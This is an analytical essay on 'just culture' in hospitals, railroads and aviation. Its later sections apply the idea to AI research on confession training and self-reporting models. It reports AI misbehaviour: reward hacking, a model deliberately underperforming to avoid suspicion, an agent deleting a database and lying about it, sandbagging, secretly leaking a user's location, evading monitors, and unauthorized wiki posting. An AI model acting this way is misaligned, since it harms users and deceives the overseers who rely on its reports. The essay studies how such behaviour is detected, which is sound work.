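Organizations often use a flowchart to try to make these judgments consistent. In Reason's version, a manager answers questions about intention, drugs, rule-breaking, training and past conduct, then reaches a verdict somewhere between sabotage and blameless error. Critics object that the process starts with a person under suspicion. It can also make a manager's opinion look like the result of an objective test. Oates compares the process to a "sausage machine". Dekker said in an interview with AHRQ PSNet that Americans typically treat just culture as a mechanism for holding employees accountable.

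In a paper on what makes restorative just culture succeed, Boskeljon-Horst, Steinmetz and Dekker (2024) write about the damage done by "being just cultured". The phrase is theirs, and they do not quote workers using it. They also cite Stretton's earlier conclusion that reforms made in the name of just culture were more symbolic than real.

*Managing accidents using retributive justice mechanisms: When the just culture policy gets done to you* (Heraghty, Rae and Dekker, 2020) is the main study of people subject to just-culture policies, and examined how those involved in five accidents perceived what followed. In all five, the organization had used retributive methods in its analysis. Heraghty and colleagues concluded that this harmed individuals' mental health and the organization's learning and performance. The wording of the accident analysis also affected how people saw the process and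 whether they were willing to take part.

Five accidents can show that a just-culture policy may feel like punishment, but not how often it does. All five involved retributive methods, so there was no comparison with accidents that managers handled differently. An accident can also damage someone's mental health however the employer responds. Participants' accounts are weak evidence about an organization's performance.

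The best reply is that without a written procedure, employees depend entirely on a manager's mood. Three-quarters of both the pilots and the managers in Schuit and Scott's survey thought a decision tree would be a good way for their airline to judge culpability. They disagreed about how far to trust it:

| Chosen as one of the three most important statements | Pilots | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees are valuable for deciding on culpability | 27% | 55% |
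| They are an objective way to look at events | 21% | 40% |
| Interpreting them is difficult and subjective | 39% | 25% |

Schuit and Scott also asked 17 pilots and managers to apply a decision tree based on Reason's to an incident they knew about. All but two struggled, and those two were managers who had used a similar chart before. People who favour a decision tree may therefore never have tried to use one.

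Mersey Care rejected the conventional decision tree but still introduced a four-step framework in 2019 because staff, unions and managers wanted one. The framework is meant to help managers understand an event from the employee's position and avoid a formal investigation. This suggests that the disagreement is more about what a written procedure should be for than whether to have one.

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues describe an airline that goes further. After a puzzling flight, the crew can watch a replay built from the aircraft's data and explain what they were thinking. A written agreement rules out any disciplinary process afterwards, and the crew can ask nearly everyone else to leave the room for sensitive discussions. The airline gets a fuller account but gives up the option to punish even a reckless crew. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues do not report whether flights became safer.

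### Staffing, equipment and management decisions

A manager may use a flowchart to clear an employee and still leave the hazard in place. Dekker describes an anaesthetist who, at the end of an operation, meant to give a drug to reverse a patient's paralysis but gave a second dose of the paralysing drug instead. The two vials lay side by side in a drawer, both with yellow labels and caps. The patient suffered no lasting harm. The anaesthetist told colleagues and learned that they had made the same mistake and knew of the danger, but none had spoken up. Consoling the anaesthetist would have been right, but the vials would still have been easy to confuse.

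Just culture could help there, because the hospital may not have known about the vials. It offers much less when managers already know. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues drew on seven cases, five of them from the Dutch armed forces, and in three of these workers had repeatedly raised the problem:

- A specialist in air transport told a supervisor six times that a load of dangerous goods was badly packed and labelled. The supervisor sent it anyway. Inspectors happened to be at the destination, and the specialist received 15 fines of up to €1,500 each. The fines did not stand, but the specialist burned out and left the profession.
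- Air traffic controllers reported that their radio system kept failing and asked for flights to stop. Managers reduced traffic but kept it moving.
- Military aircrews complained for five years about sleeping in tents during training. They received threats to their careers before they got partial improvements.

Nobody in these cases was hiding an honest mistake, so a promise not to punish mistakes would have added little. Just culture is based on the assumption that managers lack information and would act on it if they had it. These cases show that the assumption can be wrong, but not how often it is, because Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues did not choose a representative sample. Two of the researchers had also taken part in the cases as observers or facilitators.

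Blaming the person at the controls is also quicker than tracing a decision made years before. Cromie's example is a high-speed train that derailed near Santiago de Compostela in Spain in 2013. The driver had taken a curve at about twice the speed limit after talking on a mobile phone, and four days after the crash he faced 79 counts of homicide. But the call had come from a railway colleague on duty, and the track operator had not fitted equipment that would have limited the train's speed. The operator's safety director did not face charges until 2017.

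In some settings, it is pointless to classify a person's behaviour as error or recklessness. McCarthy discusses Irish care homes where one resident attacks another without being able to understand or intend the act. Responsibility then has to rest with the organization, which decides on staffing and on who lives together.

Defenders can fairly answer that this misuses just culture. Reason and Marx both told managers to look for faults in the system, and the Premier Health newsletter advises staff to do so at every step of the flowchart. Four of the seven managers Schuit and Scott interviewed said an investigation should always consider what the airline knew or could have known. Marx's grades don't exempt managers either. An executive who knowingly runs a ward with too few nurses is taking a risk that someone could judge justified, mistaken or reckless.

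But the people who fill in the flowchart usually work for the executive. Lea and colleagues note that the great majority of recommendations from serious-incident investigations are weak, such as reminders, retraining and new policies aimed at individuals. An organization could show that it takes the principle seriously by publishing how many of its just-culture reviews examined a manager's decision and how many led to a change in staffing or equipment.

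### The case for accountability

The research on outcomes also supports Marx, who has argued since 2001 that managers should judge employees by their choices and not by the results. People don't do this without help. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave 692 people a case in which either a doctor or the patient chose a heart operation that relieves pain and adds about five years of life but kills 8 percent of patients. When the doctor had chosen, participants rated the decision an average of 1.81 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed, on a scale from −3 to 3. Even participants who said outcomes should not count rated the decision higher when the operation succeeded.

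If good intentions are not enough, a procedure that makes managers examine the employee's choice before the outcome might help. In an inexpensive experiment, researchers could give managers the same incident with different outcomes and randomly assign half of them to use a flowchart. If the flowchart works, the patient's outcome should have less influence on the managers who used it. This would address the criticism that flowcharts only disguise prejudice, though it would not settle who ought to judge.

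Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two physicians prominent in patient safety, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2009 that hospitals had taken "no blame" too far. Their leading example was hand hygiene. They argued that a doctor who habitually fails to clean their hands is not making a slip, and that patients bear the consequences. They wanted hospitals first to make sure that good evidence supports the hand-hygiene rule, that staff understand it and that nothing makes it hard to follow. They proposed that doctors who still ignored the rule after fair warning and auditing should face penalties, including temporary loss of the right to treat patients.

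This argument does not show whether penalties reduce infections, but it has a strength that critics can overlook. Punishment deprives an organization of information mainly when the organization depends on people to report themselves. Observers can watch whether doctors clean their hands, so a hospital could penalize that lapse without losing many reports. It could not do the same for a dosing mix-up that only the nurse knows about. A hospital can therefore penalize observable lapses while protecting staff who report their own errors, provided that staff believe managers will not extend the penalties. Pronovost's later essay, *The beautiful power of accountability*, has a gentler tone and describes accountability as a matter of trust and commitment, not fear.

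The most recent evidence offered in favour of just culture is ECRI's *The quiet power of accountability* (2025), which draws on two decades of AHRQ's hospital survey and on data from 12 industries. According to the press release, *Analysis of punitive workplace cultures across industries signals improvements are still needed for healthcare workers*, organizations committed to just culture can improve their rate of punitive responses to error by as much as 35 percent in a year.

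"As much as" describes the best result, not a typical one. It is also unclear whether the 35 percent fall is relative or in percentage points. If 40 percent of responses were punitive, a relative fall would leave 26 percent, while a fall in percentage points would leave 5. The release mentions no comparison group and no data on harm to patients. ECRI also has a financial interest, because in 2024 it bought The Just Culture Company, the training and consulting firm that Marx founded. Staff of both organizations wrote the article. The figure may still be correct, but an independent evaluator should check it before a hospital relies on it.

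ECRI also found that aviation, which many advocates treat as the model for just culture, ranked with policing and emergency medical services as the most punitive towards human error, while health care was among the least punitive. Aviation is nevertheless very safe, so either ECRI's measure does not capture what protects aviation staff who report errors, or an industry can become that safe while still treating many mistakes harshly.

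### A failed idea or one rarely tried

Results may be weak because protecting people from punishment does not reduce harm, or because few organizations have protected them. Critics of the slogan mostly favour the second explanation, and advocates find it convenient. Kumah, who recommends just culture, concedes that many organizations struggle to turn its theoretical benefits into lasting results. But if every disappointing result counts as poor implementation, no evidence could show that the idea is wrong.

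To tell the explanations apart, an evaluator has to measure each step between the policy and its effect on patients, and compare the results with those at similar sites.

| Finding | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Managers discipline people as before, and harm does not fall | The organization never carried out the policy, so the idea remains untested |
| Discipline changes, but staff report no more than before | Staff do not believe the promise, or something other than fear keeps them quiet |
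| Staff report more, but little corrective action follows | Managers lacked the will or the means to act, not the information |
| All of these improve, but harm falls no faster than elsewhere | The idea fails, or its effect is too small for the study to detect |

Culture surveys are a poor way to check whether managers have changed. Boskeljon-Horst and co-workers, writing about safety-culture assessments, found little evidence that these predict accidents. They cite a case in which the assessment pointed in the wrong direction. Disciplinary records are more direct. If managers really judge choices and not results, employees who behaved in the same way should face the same risk of discipline whether or not anyone was hurt:

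*outcome gap = share disciplined when the patient was harmed − share disciplined when the patient was not*

Suppose a hospital disciplines 30 percent of nurses whose medication slips injured a patient and 5 percent of those whose similar slips did not. A working just-culture policy should bring that 25-point gap close to zero. The auditors who decide which slips were similar should not know what happened to the patients, since that knowledge would bias them too. The overall rate of discipline for honest errors must also fall, because a hospital that punished every slip would have no gap.

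A trial that did not check whether hospitals carried out the policy would probably be a waste of money. Even if every hospital did so, detecting a fall of a tenth in harm would take about 11,000 patient records in each group. If only 30 percent of them changed how they treated staff, the average fall would be 3 percent, and each group would need roughly 125,000 records. Funders would do better to begin with hospitals that agree to open their disciplinary files and to introduce the policy in a randomly assigned order. The researchers should also define adequate implementation before anyone sees the figures on harm, so that neither side can change the definition to suit the result.

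## Rewarding AI models for disclosing misbehaviour

Developers of AI models face a version of the problem that just culture addresses. If they penalize the misbehaviour they detect, a model may learn to hide it, so some researchers reward disclosure instead. In experiments since 2025, this training has made models report much more of their misbehaviour, including some they previously denied. The experiments have not shown that misbehaviour becomes rarer.

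### How penalties can teach concealment

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (usually a program or another AI model) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can penalize only what it detects:

*average penalty = rate of misbehaviour × probability of detection × size of the penalty*

Training can lower the average penalty by reducing either of the first two terms, so a model that cheats undetectably gets the same score as one that has stopped cheating.

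Cheating of this kind is often reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, a coding model might write a program that passes the grader's tests without doing what the user asked. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that the AI company Anthropic documented in its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

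Questioning a model afterwards does not reliably reveal misbehaviour. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) mentions a coding agent from Replit that reportedly deleted a live company database and then lied about it when the user asked.

### Confession training

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described one remedy in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025). The training has four steps:

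1. The model answers a user's request as usual, and a grader scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
2. A system message, which comes from the developer and not the user, asks for a confession. The model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, says whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
3. A separate grader scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.
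4. Training applies this second score only to the confession. It cannot raise or lower the score for the answer.

When training rewards a confession separately from the answer, a model that cheated keeps whatever reward the cheating earned and gets another for admitting it. If credit for the confession counted towards the answer's reward instead, training might favour misbehaving in order to have something to confess.

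OpenAI compares the method to a religious confessional. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares it to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in. The researchers did not draw the parallels below with hospitals, railroads and airlines, and no experiment has tested them.

Separating the rewards works somewhat like the railroads' close-call system, in which a neutral third party does not tell the railroad who filed a report. But confession training covers more conduct than a just culture does, because admitting deliberate cheating can earn as much confession reward as admitting an honest mistake. It is also stricter in one way, because the grader that scores the answer still penalizes any misbehaviour it finds there.

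Barak and colleagues expect honesty to win out because telling the truth is usually easier than constructing a convincing lie. A model that rigged a test can simply show how it did so, and a grader can check one specific admission more easily than it can search a whole answer for faults. Their argument does not need a perfect grader. Honesty is the better strategy as long as:

*probability that the grader accepts an honest confession > probability that it accepts a false denial*

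Training favours an honest confession over a false denial if the grader accepts the confession even slightly more often. This condition is easy to meet for blatant cheating, but it could fail for subtle misbehaviour. If a grader accepts a false denial 98 percent of the time because the tampering is hard to spot, but accepts a true account only 90 percent of the time because the explanation is hard to follow, training would favour the denial.

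### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, scheming, invented facts and disobedience. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all responses, not of the responses in which the model misbehaved. The second figure depends on how often it misbehaved:

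*share of misbehaviour left unconfessed = 4.4% ÷ share of responses with misbehaviour*

The model left about 9 percent of its misbehaviour unconfessed if it misbehaved in half of its responses, and 44 percent if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. The tests were meant to provoke misbehaviour, so the true figure is probably closer to 9 percent.

Most of the failures to disclose happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. Hospital staff similarly fail to report events that they do not recognise as reportable, and removing penalties for disclosure does little in either case.

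OpenAI states that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. In one experiment, a model had to write text in which sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and a weaker model that was bad at counting graded the text. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whatever its real length, which often fooled the grader. Its true accuracy fell during training, but it came to admit nearly every failure, even though the same weak grader scored its confessions.

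This is encouraging for confessions, because the model still learned to be candid from a grader it could fool. It also shows why candour should not be treated as good conduct, since anyone who knew only that the rate of honest confessions was approaching 100 percent might have thought the training was going well.

Barak and colleagues later compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. Before the training, the model had often said it was unsure whether its misbehaviour was a failure to meet an objective. Afterwards, it was much more likely to identify it as one. Its confessions after behaving well were already mostly accurate and changed little.

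The improvement could come from thoroughness rather than honesty. A model that checks its answer more carefully will find more faults even if it was never hiding any. To tell the two apart, researchers need to start with a model that conceals what it did when they ask.

### Self-report fine-tuning

Li and colleagues started with such a model. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 770 short exchanges built from 385 school-level questions. Each question appeared twice, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. The user then asked whether the answer was true and got an honest reply.

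The test was very different from these quizzes. The model worked as an agent on four long tasks, and in each its instructions gave it an objective to keep secret. In one, it arranged travel for conference visitors but had to book only American Airlines, even though other flights were much cheaper. In another, it planned a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. The researchers questioned the model afterwards.

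The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. The fine-tuned model admitted to nearly all of them, and made a false confession in no more than 1 percent of the runs without one. Li and colleagues summarize this with the F1 score:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

Precision is the share of admissions that are true, and recall is the share of hidden objectives that the model admits. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

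Fine-tuning did not significantly change misbehaviour. The model completed its hidden objectives about as often as before and avoided detection by a monitoring model just as well. Its admissions also reflected what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. Success rates ranged from 45 to 100 percent, so counting every admission as a completed harm would have overstated the total.

Unexpectedly, most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers trained the model only on the honest replies, without also training it to give the false answers. The model apparently had to learn to make mistakes before learning to admit them had much effect in other situations. Teaching it to make mistakes also reduced its compliance with system instructions that conflicted with a user's request, from 72 to 61 percent.

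That side effect makes the main result harder to interpret. Only an instruction made the hidden objectives secret, so a model that follows such instructions less closely will reveal more, whether or not it is more honest. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem but doubt that it is the main explanation. They also warn that objectives a model acquires during training may behave differently from those it reads in its instructions.

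### Experiments in 2026

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) dealt with both problems in *Split Personality Training*. They tested a model that had learned its misbehaviour in training, and they kept the honesty training out of the parts of the model that produce its answers.

They tested a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained, using a method from Anthropic, to exploit invented quirks of its grader and to deny doing so. One quirk was a supposed preference for answers that mention countries' populations in brackets. The preference is not real, so an outside reader would see only an odd detail.

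Dietz and colleagues added a small set of parameters that they could switch on after the model had answered. With these on, the model reviewed its own answer as an "honest persona". The table shows how often each reviewer was right.

| Reviewer | Answers that exploited a quirk | Clean answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, before the new training | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama model that had never learned the quirks | 46.1% | 98.3% |
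| The honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The second row is a useful comparison because it shows how much a reviewer could work out from the text alone. The honest persona did much better, which suggests that it drew on information inside the model. The paper's headline contrast, 96 percent accuracy against almost none before training, is less fair. The 96 percent is an average over both kinds of answer, and by that measure the untrained model scored 50 percent by calling everything clean. Dietz and colleagues also tried several prompts for each version, reported the best, and trained each version only once.

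The honest persona cannot change how the model behaves, because its parameters are off while the model is answering. Dietz and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a developer can make the persona as suspicious as it likes without harming the product. But any reduction in misbehaviour would have to come from people who act on the persona's reviews.

In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to flag their own covert misbehaviour as it happened. For GPT-4.1, this cut the rate of successful, undetected misbehaviour from 56 to 6 percent but did not make the misbehaviour itself less common.

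*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes another method. It compares a model's internal activity on the data that taught it a hidden behaviour with its activity on neutral data, then trains a small add-on to produce self-reports that match the difference. The method would suit a developer who still has the training data and wants to know what the model learned from it.

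### Counting misbehaviour independently

AI researchers have a large advantage over hospitals because they can plant known misbehaviour and count how much of it goes unreported. Hospitals cannot deliberately injure patients to test whether nurses report it, so the US health inspectors had to estimate unreported harm by having reviewers search patients' records. Li and colleagues could calculate the equivalent figure directly because they controlled which runs included a hidden objective.

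Hospitals that try to infer harm from report counts don't know what share of incidents is reported. For AI models, tests with planted cases could estimate that share. If a model confesses to misbehaviour 300 times in everyday use, and tests show that it confesses to 90 percent of planted cases, the true number is about 333, assuming the same rate applies in everyday use and no confessions are false. But planted cases may be easier to confess to than the misbehaviour a developer most wants to know about. If the model confessed to only 30 percent of that misbehaviour, 300 confessions would mean 1,000 cases.

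There is evidence that self-reports can be reliable in one setting and not in another. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) examined models that had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The models' self-reports could differ from their behaviour, depending on the subject of those examples. The paper therefore cautions against relying on self-reports alone to monitor models.

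A developer also needs an equivalent of chart review, in which people or more capable systems examine a random sample of ordinary responses without seeing the confessions. The model's written reasoning is another source of evidence. Barak and colleagues found that in many of their tests a monitoring system did worse with confessions than with this reasoning, though confessions sometimes helped. The tests mostly concerned the influence of hints and biases, which confessions were not designed to address. Even so, Stavropoulou and colleagues' review of hospital reporting systems had a similar result.

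### Useful detail or an easy reward

Site 4, the railroad pilot with the most reports per worker, received many reports with too little detail to be useful. Confessions from AI models could have the same weakness, because a grader can reward an admission that is true but omits what an investigator most needs to know.

Barak and colleagues found a mild case of incomplete disclosure in a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The model had read that its developer would not release it if it scored above 50 percent. This was the only test on which they report an apparent decline after confession training. In most of the supposed failures, which they call borderline, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the threshold. The motive is the important part for safety, since wrong answers alone could mean only that the questions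 were hard.

Rewarding accuracy can also make disclosures shorter. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), researchers rewarded models for naming the factors that had influenced their answers. The explanations became more precise, partly because they were shorter and so contained fewer false statements. The paper warns that such explanations may leave out context that human overseers need.

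How much a model discloses depends considerably on how an investigator asks. Li and colleagues divided each hidden objective into three details and recovered between 28 and 100 percent of them, depending on the task. They recovered the most when they started with a multiple-choice question and then asked open ones. When they began with an open question about the secret, the model denied or refused more often. A single fixed request for a confession may therefore miss a good deal that a short conversation would bring out. The closest railroad equivalent to such a conversation is Metro-North's follow-up interviews with workers.

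A deeper problem is that confessions are also graded, so a model may learn to confess whatever it believes the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, tested whether reinforcement learning makes models follow what they believe their grader rewards. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

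| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Similar trends appeared on some other coding and alignment tasks, though not always as strongly.

Højmark and colleagues did not study confessions in this experiment, so its implications for them are inferences. The late version kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, so rewarding honest confessions may well produce them. But a model that follows its grader will be honest only to the extent that it predicts a reward for honesty. Its confessions could be accurate where a grader can check them and unreliable elsewhere.

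Confession training also leaves the reward for successful cheating in place. Højmark and colleagues found that training an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests made it more than twice as sensitive to its grader's supposed preferences. The confession reward does not cause this problem, but a model that is still rewarded for cheating in its answers may become more sensitive to graders in general, including the one that scores its confessions.

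Using the same method, researchers could plant identical misbehaviour in two copies of a model, then train one on documents in which confession graders reward long lists of minor faults and the other on documents in which they reward naming the most serious fault. If the copies confessed to different things, their confessions would depend partly on what each copy had learned about the graders' preferences.

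### What developers do with confessions

Hospitals and railroads often collected reports but changed little in response. Most published experiments on self-reporting models end once the model confesses or flags misbehaviour, so they do not show whether developers would act on the reports more than hospitals and railroads did. OpenAI presents confessions mainly as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis.

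Penalizing a model for what it confesses would discourage confession, so corrective action has to change something else, much as just culture directs managers' attention to the system rather than the employee. In the word-count experiment, the developer could replace the weak grader with a simple program that counts words. The trick would then stop earning a reward, and further training should make it less common. In everyday use, a confession could also prompt a person to check an agent's work before anything irreversible happens.

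Even indirect use of confessions may not be entirely safe. Højmark and colleagues changed o3's behaviour by training it on documents about what its grader rewarded. A model might become less candid after learning from its training data that developers use confessions against models, even if no confession had ever lowered its score. Nobody seems to have tested this.

False alarms could make confessions harder to act on. Dietz and colleagues tested equal numbers of good and bad answers, but most models misbehave in far fewer than half of their answers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers involve misbehaviour. The honest persona, at its error rates in the study, would correctly flag about 97 of them and wrongly flag about 465 clean answers, so about five out of six flags would be false. A developer might handle this with a second, more careful check, but a team that investigated every flag by hand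 would probably soon start ignoring them.

To test whether confessions reduce misbehaviour, a developer could train several models with the same staff time and computing budget. Engineers would use confessions to find and repair flawed graders for half of the models, and their usual methods for the other half. The developer would then compare how often the two groups cheated on new tasks where it could verify cheating without asking the model. This experiment would be much easier to arrange than persuading hospitals to adopt a policy in random order. If 10 percent of runs normally involved cheating, about 3,200 test runs in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 8 percent. The developer would need somewhat more runs if results varied between models trained in the same way.

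### How models differ from employees

The record from hospitals and railroads is more useful for deciding what to measure in AI models than for predicting the results, because training changes a model in ways that no workplace policy changes an employee. A nurse who hears that managers will not punish honest mistakes still has to decide whether to believe them. Training alters the model itself, so confessing could become a habit that does not depend on anything like trust, and the slow growth of trust that held back several railroad pilot programs may have no counterpart. However, self-report fine-tuning made GPT-4.1 worse at following unrelated instructions, a side effect that an amnesty for nurses does not have. Experiments are also easier with models, because developers can copy a model, question the copies separately and discard them.

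### Disclosure by AI companies

Companies also decide whether to disclose what their models have done. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Later that month, it published six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour, including cases where models acted without authorization or evaded oversight, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026).

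This is voluntary disclosure. Under a no-fault scheme, by contrast, a regulator or neutral body would promise not to penalize a company for incidents it reported promptly. Aviation has two models for this. The FAA is lenient towards airlines that report their own violations, and Denmark combines immunity with compulsory reporting. Anyone designing a similar scheme for AI companies would have to decide which incidents qualify and whether protection ends when someone is hurt. Railroads and airlines both found it hard to agree on these points.

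The number of reports a company publishes would not show how often its models misbehave, for the same reason that hospital report counts do not measure harm. Outsiders uncovered the wiki episode by reconstructing deleted pages from the site's edit history. Such evidence does not depend on a company's willingness to report, so it could help show how much the company's own disclosures leave out.
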